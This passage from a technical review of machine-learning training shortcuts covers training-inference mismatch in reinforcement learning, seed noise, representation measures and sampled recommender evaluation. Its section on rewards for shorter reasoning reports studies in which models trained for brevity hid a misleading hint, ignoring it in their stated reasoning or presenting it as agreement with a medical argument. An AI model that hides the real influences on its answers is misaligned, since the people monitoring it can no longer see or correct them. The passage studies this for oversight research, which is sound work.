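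Using more precise numbers for the router also reduces the mismatch. In the 30-billion-parameter model, Qiu and colleagues found the largest mismatch when the inference engine used 8-bit numbers for the router too. BF16 reduced it, and 32-bit numbers gave little further benefit.

### The case for FP16

Qi, Liu and colleagues argued in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (October 2025) that the number format was the root cause of the problem. In the older FP16 format, which also has 16 bits, the next number above 1 is about 1.0010, compared with 1.0078 in BF16, so FP16 rounds eight times more finely. Its range is much smaller, so tiny gradients can become zero. Training programs prevent this by multiplying the loss by a large number before computing the gradients and dividing the gradients by the same number afterwards.

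Qi and colleagues built a test that a sound method should pass, using 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had solved in 20% to 80% of 40 attempts. This range excluded trivial and unsolvable problems. In BF16, uncorrected GRPO reached 73% accuracy on these problems in one software framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. Token-level truncation delayed the collapse and raised the peaks to 82% and 88%. Masking whole answers kept training stable, but accuracy reached only 95%. With FP16 in both engines, a simple policy gradient with untruncated weights was enough to reach 99%.

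FP16 probably improved training because it brought the training and inference engines closer to agreement, making the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller. Training in BF16 also became stable when the inference engine used 32-bit numbers, although generation then took nearly three times as long. More accurate answers from FP16 do not explain the improvement. Before the reinforcement learning, the model's scores on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, were 29.9% with BF16, 30.9% with FP16 and 28.4% with 32-bit numbers. FP16 also improved training for a 14-billion-parameter model, a mixture of experts and a model trained with LoRA.

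### A reference with no mismatch

Changing the number format alters every calculation, so it cannot completely isolate the mismatch. In work that first appeared in May 2026, Zhong and colleagues instead built VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match the training engine's bit for bit. It uses the same model code and kernels as the training engine and adds numbers in the same order no matter how many answers it processes together. It therefore provides an exact baseline for judging the shortcut of using a separate, faster engine.

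The first experiments used a method that makes a single update from each batch, so the weights could not become outdated between generation and training. In a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts, training with vLLM improved the model until step 280 and then made it worse. The average training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and the score on the 2024 AIME fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the same training reached a reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534. A model with 1.7 billion parameters was also much more stable with VeXact. The mismatch alone can therefore destabilise training.

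GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of answers. To prevent large changes, it limits the effect of tokens whose new probability differs too much from the old one. The old probability can come from either the training engine or the inference engine, and Zhong and colleagues found that training the 1.7-billion-parameter model failed with both. With the training engine's value, the average reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40, partly recovered, then collapsed to nearly zero after about 1,665 steps. With the inference engine's value, it fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. With VeXact, it remained around 0.93. Tests with two more random starts, a Llama model and a second dataset supported the result.

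A standard measure of how far the model had moved from its old probabilities did not reveal the first failure. It stayed close to its value in the VeXact run for 700 steps, while the reward was already falling. The errors differed systematically between tokens with positive and negative advantages, so averaging could hide them even though they biased the updates.

Zhong and colleagues then used VeXact to compare the corrections. Truncating the weights of individual tokens and rejecting answers with a large total mismatch together came closest to the exact run. Rejection worked better when the mismatch was measured between the two engines with the same model weights than between the updated model and the inference engine. The second measure also includes changes from ordinary learning, so using it can discard answers because the model has improved.

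### The gap between the trained and the deployed model

Reweighting corrects the gradient for the training engine's probabilities, but users receive answers from the inference engine. An update might raise the probability of a correct token from 0.48 to 0.51 in the training engine, while the inference engine computes 0.49 from the same weights. With only one other candidate, a deployed model that always picks the more probable token would still answer wrongly. Qi and colleagues call this the deployment gap.

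Masking reached 95% accuracy, compared with 99% for FP16, and this difference is cited as evidence of the gap. But masking also discards answers and makes the updates noisier, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from deployment. Testing the same trained weights in both engines would measure that directly.

Zhong and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, using the inference engine's old probabilities in the update, and rechecked earlier answers after the weights had changed. Over the first ten steps, the probabilities of 17.3% of the tokens moved in the wrong direction for their advantage. With VeXact, none did. So an update can fail to have the intended effect even when it accounts for how the answers were drawn.

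### Delayed weights and numerical error

Many systems save more time by generating new answers while the training engine is still updating the weights. The inference engine then uses an old copy. Li and colleagues separate this delay from numerical error by calculating one more probability, with the old weights in the training engine. For each token,

total difference = (log p_new − log p_old) + (log p_old − log q).

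Here p_new and p_old are the training engine's probabilities with the new and old weights, and q is the inference engine's probability. The first bracket reflects only the effect of the delay, and the second reflects only the numerical error.

In one experiment, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps, three times per setting. In one setting, the inference engine used 8-bit numbers. In another, it used BF16 but kept the initial weights throughout. The table gives the distance between each resulting model and a model trained without either problem, divided by the usual distance between two models trained without either problem. A value near 1 means the difference is no larger than random variation.

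| Correction | 8-bit engine: distance | 8-bit engine: accuracy, % | Old weights: distance | Old weights: accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 26.4 | 345 | 0.2 |
| Truncated importance sampling | 0.74 | 43.2 | 4.50 | 20.9 |
| Score centering | 0.80 | 46.5 | 31.7 | 12.2 |
| Both | 1.11 | 46.0 | 2.10 | 32.0 |

The model solved 8.2% of the puzzles before training and 46.5% after training without either problem. Score centering, which Marek and Ryabinin introduced in 2026, subtracts the average gradient over the tokens that the inference engine could have drawn. In the example with answers A and B, that average is 0.02, so subtracting it removes the false update. Score centering almost fully repaired training with 8-bit generation but worked poorly with old weights.

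Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two errors develop. The numerical error stayed at about 0.02 per token, so it added roughly the same bias at every step. The error from old weights began near zero and grew about a hundredfold, because each biased update moved the training weights further from the old copy and increased the bias of the next update.

Importance sampling limits this feedback only while the importance weights remain fairly even. If one token in four has a weight of 4 and the others have a weight of 0, the batch's effective size is only a quarter of its actual size. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, importance sampling began to fail at step 11, when the effective size fell below half the actual size. Li and colleagues therefore correct each kind of error separately and also send the current model weights to the inference engine whenever the effective size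 falls below half. This kept the distance within twice the random variation for both models, but the smaller model's final accuracy was 31.7%, about the same as with the two earlier corrections combined. Keeping the engine's initial model weights for all 40 steps is also a severe test, since an engine that updates more often would accumulate less error.

### Where the rounding happens

The two engines may not need to match in every calculation. In *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (October 2026), Ke, Cai and Wang identified particular places where they round differently. A compiler can fuse several operations into one kernel, which keeps intermediate results in 32 bits, while separate kernels round each intermediate result to BF16. For example, suppose a program keeps two digits and multiplies an intermediate result of 1.46 by 3. Rounding first gives 1.5 × 3, or 4.5, while rounding only at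 the end gives 4.38, which becomes 4.4.

Ke and colleagues first switched compilation on or off separately in each engine. Training was stable when both engines used it or neither did, and collapsed when only one did. Training with no compilation was stable even without more precise numbers, which suggests that agreement between the engines matters more than precision.

Fusion changed the rounding in three groups of operations. The most important was the calculation that encodes each token's position by rotating the vectors that attention compares. Ordinary BF16 training collapsed in four Qwen-family models. Making the training engine keep this calculation's intermediate results in 32 bits, as the inference engine already did, prevented the collapse in every run and added only 0.9% to 2.0% to the time for computing the updates.

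This repair reduced the average mismatch, measured before training, by only 22% in one model, 9% in another and 3% in a third. A small part of the mismatch can therefore cause most of the damage, so its average size is a poor guide to risk. Ke and colleagues suggest that errors in some places affect the updates more than errors elsewhere, but they did not establish why this calculation is so sensitive. Their tests covered one family of models and two mathematics datasets.

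### Does the optimisation cause the mismatch?

Zhang, Li and colleagues argued in *Beyond Precision* (February 2026) that the mismatch is mainly an optimisation problem. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 13,000 mathematics problems. The smaller model's accuracy collapsed after about 300 steps, as the mismatch rose sharply. Reducing the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ kept the mismatch low. They suggested that large updates move the weights into regions where the model amplifies rounding errors.

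Their remedy starts with the normal learning rate and later halves it repeatedly, down to a tenth of the original. The timing of the halvings depends on the length of the answers, which roughly tripled within a few steps, well before the collapse. Errors can build up more in longer answers. Zhang and colleagues prove that the bias in the gradient is at most proportional to the square of the length, so tripling the length raises this limit ninefold.

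In the 4-billion-parameter model, the answers lengthened at about step 110. Halving the learning rate every 125 or 204 steps prevented the collapse, but halving it every 250 steps only delayed it. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the answers lengthened at about step 90, and halving the rate every 160 steps worked best. Zhang and colleagues recommend an interval of about 1.8 times the step at which the answers lengthen, a rule based on these two models.

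They also found that training collapsed with FP16, which conflicts with the results of Qi and colleagues. The two groups used different models and data, and FP16 reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it. The remaining error may still grow if training continues long enough at a high learning rate.

A lower learning rate reduces the damage from almost any source of noise, so its success does not show that numerical error is harmless. In the analysis by Zhang and colleagues, halving the rate roughly halves the progress per step but cuts the noise penalty to a quarter. The comparison with VeXact is stronger evidence about the cause, because it removed the mismatch and left the training method unchanged. The two findings are compatible if numerical differences start the problem and the optimisation then amplifies them. Li and colleagues found a constant numerical error, but their runs lasted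 only 40 steps, well short of the point where Zhang and colleagues saw it grow. Running VeXact with the models and data of Zhang and colleagues would test this explanation.

### Rewards for shorter reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens, so developers change the reward to train models to shorten it. They want the same answers with fewer tokens and don't intend to make the reasoning less informative.

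People can read a model's reasoning, or have another model read it, to look for unwanted behaviour. Two 2025 papers, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* by Korbak and colleagues and *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan and colleagues, raised the concern that pressure to be brief could remove the parts that reveal such behaviour. Later results were mixed. A 2025 study by MacDermott and colleagues found that penalising the number of words had no consistent effect on how easy the reasoning was to monitor, while Kaufmann and colleagues found in 2026 that a length penalty made monitoring harder in simple artificial tasks.

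Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested three kinds of length reward in October 2026:

- ThinkPrune cuts off every answer at a fixed number of tokens and gives a reward only if the remaining text contains the correct result. It puts no pressure on answers that already fit.
- L1 states a target length in the prompt. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, minus a penalty proportional to the distance from the target in either direction.
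- The group length penalty compares answers to the same question. If three correct answers have 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, their length scores are 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The method multiplies these by a constant and adds them to the reward. A wrong answer can lose reward for being long but cannot gain any for being short.

They applied these methods to Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B, using 2,223 competition math problems. They tested L1 at three target lengths, which brought the total to 15 combinations of model and setting.

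### What the shorter reasoning revealed

Faithfulness means that the written reasoning accurately reflects how the model decides. Nobody can observe this directly, so Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured whether the reasoning for one case helps other models predict the answer to a similar case. If a is the share of correct predictions, the score is

(a with reasoning − a without) / (1 − a without).

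If the reasoning raises correct predictions from 70% to 80%, it provides 10 of the 30 points still available, or 33%.

The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations. L1 shortened Olmo3-7B's reasoning by about 70% and reduced its score from 38.4% to about 21%. The group length penalty shortened Qwen3-4B's reasoning by 75% and reduced its score from 32.7% to 23.0%. But the same penalty shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% while its score rose from 29.8% to 33.1%. ThinkPrune shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 42% and Olmo3-7B's by 29% without lowering their scores.

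Most of the loss in faithfulness came from models answering the same question less consistently, not from information missing from the text. On a task that asked whether a patient had diabetes, the original Olmo3-7B based its answers on the patient's glucose level and cited it in its reasoning. After L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens, the model still described glucose as the main factor in its reasoning, but its answers followed glucose less reliably. Consistency fell from 99.4% to 83.5%, and the faithfulness score fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. Across all combinations, changes in the score correlated more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46).

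The reasoning text itself also became less useful when a small difference between two cases changed the model's answer. In such cases, the original models' reasoning already made predictions 2 to 3 percentage points worse. Training for brevity made them another 3 to 8 points worse in 10 of the 15 combinations.

Monitorability is whether a reader who sees only the reasoning can detect a particular influence on the answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added misleading information to the questions and asked another language model to judge whether the information had affected the answers. They scored these judgements from 0 to 1, counting both detected influences and false alarms.

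When the added information revealed the user's opinions, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, even when its reasoning was up to 70% shorter. Even very short reasoning often began by summarising the user and relating the answer to the user's views.

Training models to reason more briefly did clear harm on medical questions with a misleading hint, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. Most trained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less, but L1 with a target of 512 tokens lowered scores by more than 0.2 on all three models, including from 0.87 to 0.62 for Qwen3-4B. How much the reasoning was shortened relative to the original model mattered more than its final length. After L1 training with that target, Olmo3-7B wrote longer reasoning than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, yet scored only 0.49, compared with 0.83.

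The shorter reasoning hid the hint in two ways. When Qwen3-8B gave the suggested answer, the monitor judged that the reasoning had ignored the hint in 40% of cases, up from 6% before training. The share of cases in which Qwen3-4B mentioned the hint but presented it as agreeing with a medical argument rose from 11% to 37%.

These comparisons are with the original models. A closer comparison would be with the same models after the same mathematics training without a length reward, because that training alone could make answers to medical or personal questions less consistent. The results come from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters answering single questions. Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not test models that carry out long tasks with tools, where people may rely more on monitoring the reasoning.

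## How can a side effect be told from noise or from another cause?

Training a model twice on the same data with different random seeds produces two different models. The seed is a number that determines a program's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. A model trained with a shortcut therefore differs from one trained without it even if the shortcut has no systematic effect. The two runs may also differ in other settings.

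Five tests help to separate these explanations. They are listed roughly from strongest to weakest evidence that a shortcut caused a difference.

### Five tests

The most direct test compares the model with an exact reference, which doesn't use the shortcut. If the two runs are otherwise identical, and the same difference in results recurs when researchers repeat them, the shortcut caused it. The comparison doesn't show which part of the shortcut was responsible. It is also weaker evidence if the reference differs in some other way. In the tests by Lewis-Lim and colleagues, for example, the original models had not received the mathematics training that the models being tested had.

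When there is no exact result to compare against, researchers can vary the strength of the shortcut and check whether the effect changes with it, as Mimno and Thompson did with the number of negative samples. But one setting can control several things. Extra negative samples strengthened the cone of word vectors, but also gave the model more information about which words do not occur together.

A matched control disturbs the model by the same amount as the shortcut, but in a different way. Kaya, for example, used random errors the same size as the rounding errors. If the control has the same effect, the shortcut still caused the change, but its particular form did not matter. This test needs many controls. With only six, a rounding error that acted like another random draw would still give the lowest of the seven results one time in seven, which is too often to settle the question. With 19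 controls, that chance falls to one in twenty.

A targeted repair tests a suspected cause by removing it and changing nothing else. If the side effect disappears, that cause was necessary under those conditions. If the side effect remains, the suspected cause may still contribute, because another cause may be enough to produce the effect alone. In one Llama-style model, rotating Adam's axes hardly reduced the outlier features until a change to attention removed a second cause. A repair that would help with almost any problem, such as lowering the learning rate, is weak evidence for a particular cause.

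Repeating runs with different seeds shows only whether a difference is larger than chance would produce. The other tests need this baseline, but more seeds cannot reveal a confound present in every run. For example, repeating the original comparison of SASRec and BERT4Rec would not have revealed that SASRec's use of a single negative was hurting its performance.

The table shows which tests the evidence from earlier sections has passed. "Partly" means the test was approximate or the result was mixed, and a dash means those experiments provide no such evidence.

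| Shortcut and side effect | Exact reference | Varied strength | Matched control | Targeted repair | Several seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped softmax gradients: rare tokens learned badly | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| Negative sampling: opposing cones of vectors | – | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Few sampled negatives: less accurate recommenders | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Local batch statistics: leaked answers | – | – | – | Yes | – |
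| Local load balancing: worse prediction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Short sampling chains: wrong equilibrium | Partly | Yes | – | – | – |
| Truncated backpropagation: reversed gradient | Known answer | Yes | – | Yes | Partly |
| Adam: outlier features | Partly | Yes | – | Partly | – |
| LoRA: intruder dimensions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pruning: uneven loss of accuracy | Yes | Yes | – | Partly | Yes |
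| 4-bit rounding: changed refusals | Yes | Yes | Partly | – | Not applicable |
| Mismatched engines: training collapse | Yes | Partly | – | Yes | Yes |
| Rewards for brevity: less faithful reasoning | – | Partly | – | – | – |

Only three of the 13 cases have any kind of matched control. Repeated seeds are often missing too, partly because large runs use so much computing time. Local load balancing was not tested with repeated seeds, but its results were consistent enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The full row for LoRA covers only intruder dimensions and the forgetting they cause. LoRA usually causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning.

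### How far models differ by chance

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds for each of five sizes of language model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was mostly stable, and only two of the 50 runs were outliers. But models with similar accuracy often gave different answers. Their agreement was about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers. With four equally popular options, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means two models give the same answer about 63% of the time.

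Keeping the data in the same order removes little of this noise. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the loss of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied. It was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied and 0.0072 when only the order did. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) also reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on the same data in the same order.

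Fine-tuning can be noisier still. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The range of 7.7 points exceeded every effect of data or training recipe that they had measured. To compare two methods reliably, they estimate that each needs about

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

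runs, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the difference to detect. The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. With their σ of 4.4 points, a difference of 6.3 points needs about 11 runs per method, and one of 3.2 points needs about 40. Three runs, one of which went badly wrong, give only a rough value for σ, so these numbers are rough as well.

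The noise also depends on the task. Across five fine-tuning seeds, *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports variances equivalent to standard deviations of 4.3 points on a textual entailment test and 0.3 points on recognising duplicate questions.

Pairing runs that share a seed can reduce the noise. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares 3-billion-parameter models with and without preliminary training on artificial bracket sequences. Across three seeds, the average score of the models without this training varied by 0.5 points, but the gain from adding it varied by only 0.2, from 1.7 to 1.9. Pairing did not help on BLiMP, a test of grammar, where the difference ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so even its direction was uncertain.

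Testing also adds noise when a model samples its tokens at random. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each on mathematics problems and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points.

### What an average score misses

An average can stay level while individual answers change in both directions, as they did in the quantized chat models. Comparing answers one by one reveals these changes, but the number to expect from chance alone depends on the shortcut. Rounding a finished model involves no retraining, so if the original model always gives the same answers when rerun, the rounding caused every change. If a shortcut requires retraining, using a new random seed might by itself change more than a third of the answers, and only changes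 beyond that level are evidence of a side effect.

Separate results for each group can reveal a loss that barely shows in the average. If accuracy falls by 20 points in a group that makes up 5% of a test, the average falls by only one point. But results for single groups are noisier. In one of the Greek experiments, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that the model recognised from 84.7% to 17.3%, while the other two classes of statement were unaffected. If the second run had also used a shortcut, a researcher with only those two runs might have blamed the shortcut for the drop.

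Measures of social bias can be equally unstable. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) measured gender bias in copies of BERT pretrained with different random seeds. The average score varied by 0.11 between seeds, compared with the 0.05 expected if the pretraining seed made no difference.

Some changes appear only in abilities that the usual tests don't cover. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models differed only in their seeds, and their final losses were within 5% of each other. Yang and Park then fine-tuned them on a new task about angles, using groups of cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The median model scored 89% on new questions of the kind it had trained on. On questions that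 mixed the two regions, the models' best accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and many models that had done well on the first kind of question failed.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that fine-tuning greatly changed which language the models reasoned in, a change that could not be detected from accuracy. Before fine-tuning, none of 1,000 reasoning texts was in Greek. Afterwards, the released models reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time, while accuracy changed by less than it varied between random seeds.

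### Measuring internal representations

Researchers also look for side effects in a model's internal vectors. The average cosine with the mean vector measures crowding, and singular values measure how large a set of vectors or weights is along each direction. Both can change even when the model's output does not. For example, the SGNS scores do not fully determine the cosines or singular values of the word vectors.

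Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two networks or two layers. Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, describe the calculation. Both networks process the same inputs, and the dot products between the resulting vectors form one table of similarities per network. After subtracting the row and column averages to get tables K and L,

CKA = (K · L) / (‖K‖ ‖L‖),

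where K · L is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖K‖ is the square root of K · K. The result is 1 if the two tables are proportional. Rotating a network's vectors, or multiplying them all by the same number, does not affect it. This makes CKA suitable for comparing networks that store similar information in different coordinates.

Because CKA is invariant to rotation, it cannot detect side effects that depend on the coordinates. A rotation can spread the outlier features produced by Adam over the whole hidden state and make the model much easier to quantize, but the CKA between the original and rotated hidden states is exactly 1.

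CKA also gives the most weight to whatever varies most. Suppose a network represents two independent features, a with strength 3 and b with strength 1. A second network represents the same features with the strengths reversed, and its CKA with the first is only 0.22. A third represents a with strength 3 but has an unrelated feature, c, in place of b. Its CKA with the first is 0.99, even though it contains no information about b. As a second measure, Sharon and Dar train a simple classifier on each layer and compare how the classifiers divide up the inputs. Plotting these divisions makes the changes in a layer easier to interpret.

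### Equal roles, unequal strength

Ordinary training can make a network represent one feature more strongly than another that plays an equal role. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small network with 32 yes-or-no inputs to report two unrelated features. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the number of "yes" values among four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly, and each feature determined one output, so their roles were equal. Yet averaged over ten random seeds, the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer.

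Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. A feature present in 10% of the examples also accounted for less variation than an equally difficult one present in half of them, even though the network learned both. The easier feature does not always dominate. In one experiment, a common type of image network represented shape more strongly than colour, although it learned colour faster.

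Lampinen and colleagues checked whether the network used both representations by shifting its internal vectors along the direction for one feature. This reversed the network's answers about that feature without changing its other answers. The hard feature needed a smaller shift, so its low variation did not mean it was unimportant.

Common methods of analysis missed the hard feature. When the researchers kept only the two directions with the most variation, the network's output was still perfectly accurate for the easy feature but no better than chance for the hard one, which needed at least four directions. Representational similarity analysis, which compares tables of similarities much as CKA does, also gave misleading results. It rated two networks that both computed hard features as less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones.

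A network's representation can therefore change without changing its behaviour, but the change can still affect later training. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the network's internal vectors, using a label that both features predicted equally well. The classifiers learned to rely mainly on the easy feature when both features predicted the label reliably.

Yang and Park found a stronger effect on later training. They trained two models that had generalised poorly to match the internal vectors of a good one, first on ordinary pretraining text and then during fine-tuning. Accuracy on the mixed questions rose to 28% and 27%. Matching the good model's predictions on the pretraining text instead made the predictions more alike but left accuracy at about 7%. A similar transfer between two 160-million-parameter Pythia language models raised accuracy on two-step questions from 26%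 to 40%. Two models with nearly the same outputs can therefore respond very differently to fine-tuning, so comparing only their outputs could miss a side effect that matters later.

### When the test itself takes a shortcut

An exact test of a recommender ranks the whole catalogue for every user. Many studies save time by ranking only the item the user chose and about 100 random others. If the chosen item is 100th of 10,000 in the full ranking, a random sample of 100 contains on average only one of the 99 items above it. The chosen item therefore usually ranks near the top of the sample and looks like a top-ten recommendation.

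Krichene and Rendle (2020), in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation*, showed that ranking the chosen item against a sample of competitors, instead of the full catalogue, can reverse the order of systems. Their example has three recommenders, five test cases, a catalogue of 10,000 items and 99 sampled competitors. Average precision here is 1 divided by the rank of the chosen item, averaged over the test cases.

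| System | Full ranks of the chosen items | Average precision, full | Average precision, sampled | In top ten, full | In top ten, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0.010 | 0.630 | 0% | 100% |
| B | 40, 40, 8,437, 9,266, 4,482 | 0.010 | 0.336 | 0% | 40% |
| C | 212, 2, 743, 5,342, 1,548 | 0.101 | 0.325 | 20% | 57% |

C has by far the best average precision in the full ranking and the worst in the sampled one. Repeating the test with new samples does not correct this, because the sampled result is wrong on average, like a biased gradient. The order depends on the sample size, and C comes first only with about 500 or more sampled competitors. Small samples hardly distinguish the top places. With 99 competitors, an item ranked 40th in the full ranking comes first in the sample 68% of the time.

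The simplest correction estimates the full rank from the sampled rank s as

1 + (n − 1)(s − 1) / m,

where n is the size of the catalogue and m is the number of competitors. Second place among 99 competitors then becomes an estimated rank of 102. In a test on MovieLens, the uncorrected metrics made the worst recommender look best, while the corrected ones identified the right order more often, despite being noisier. But first place in the sample always becomes an estimated rank of 1. In the example above, the correction would reduce A's average precision only to about 0.38 and C's to about 0.22, so A would still beat C. Krichene and Rendle also offer a more elaborate correction that balances bias against noise, but they recommend avoiding sampling where possible.

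A sampled test can also hide a side effect of sampled training. If a test draws competitors by popularity, the best score for identifying the user's choice is log P(d|u) − log Q(d), where P(d|u) is the probability that user u chooses item d and Q(d) is the probability of drawing d as a competitor. Uncorrected in-batch training learns this same score, so its penalty on popular items improves the test result, whereas ranking all items would expose the penalty. BERT4Rec's original evaluation drew 100 competitors by popularity. *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation* reports both sampled results, for comparison with the original, and results from ranking all items.

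Sampling remained common despite the warning. *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023) lists it as a frequent and severe flaw. *Revisiting Alternative Experimental Settings for Evaluating Top-N Item Recommendation Algorithms* (2020) finds that larger samples agree better with the full ranking and advises against sampling for small datasets. Real catalogues can contain tens of millions of items, as *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation* (2022) points out, so others have tried to improve the estimates. *Back to All-Entity Ranking* (2026) returns to full rankings for models that predict new links in changing networks.

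The full ranking is an exact reference for the sampled one, but it can also misjudge what users want, because it treats every item without a recorded interaction as a wrong answer. Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, checked both kinds of test against much denser user feedback. They measured agreement by Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two tests put the systems in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. On MovieLens, with feedback on lists of 100 films, τ was 0.43 for the full ranking, 0.36 for uniform sampling and 0.18 for sampling by popularity. For lists of ten, τ was slightly higher for sampling by popularity (0.29) than for the full ranking (0.26).

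On KuaiRec, a dataset of short videos, every test design had a negative τ, so the ordinary tests tended to put the systems in the wrong order. This may be partly because the experiment treated viewing time as a rating. On MovieLens, the dense judgements come from only 51 people. The MovieLens results favour full rankings over uniform sampling, but they do not show that either method reliably identifies the best recommender.

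### When an exact run is unaffordable

Researchers can rarely run a complete set of comparisons on large models. The 3-billion-parameter experiments in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* used about 1.07 trillion tokens, too many to repeat every combination of settings with new seeds.

Researchers can instead run exact references at several smaller model sizes and see whether the effect grows or shrinks. Van der Wal and colleagues found that representations of grammar and meaning developed along similar paths in small and larger models, which supports this approach. But both of their outlier runs, which had sudden jumps in loss, were at the largest size, 410 million parameters, so tests on the smaller models would not have revealed the problem. The strength of an effect can also change with scale. Coupled Adam, for example, improved prediction much less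 in larger models trained on more text.

The designers of a toy problem can know the correct internal representation and use it as a reference, whereas nobody knows what it would be in a real language model. When Yang and Park supplied the true coordinates of each city inside the network, accuracy on the mixed questions rose from 17% to 90%. Accuracy stayed at 17% when they shuffled the coordinates among the cities, so the improvement came from the correct geometry and not merely from giving each city a fixed label. A toy problem can show that a mechanism is possible, but separate evidence is needed to show how much that mechanism matters in a large model.

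Researchers can partly check for a side effect at full size by taking a saved copy of the model, computing the exact update for a few batches, and comparing it with the average update from the shortcut. Aicher and colleagues did something similar by periodically tracing gradients over a long window. The check can detect a biased gradient without a second training run, but it does not show how the bias will build up. The size of the error may also be a poor guide to the harm, as Ke and colleagues found with mismatched engines.
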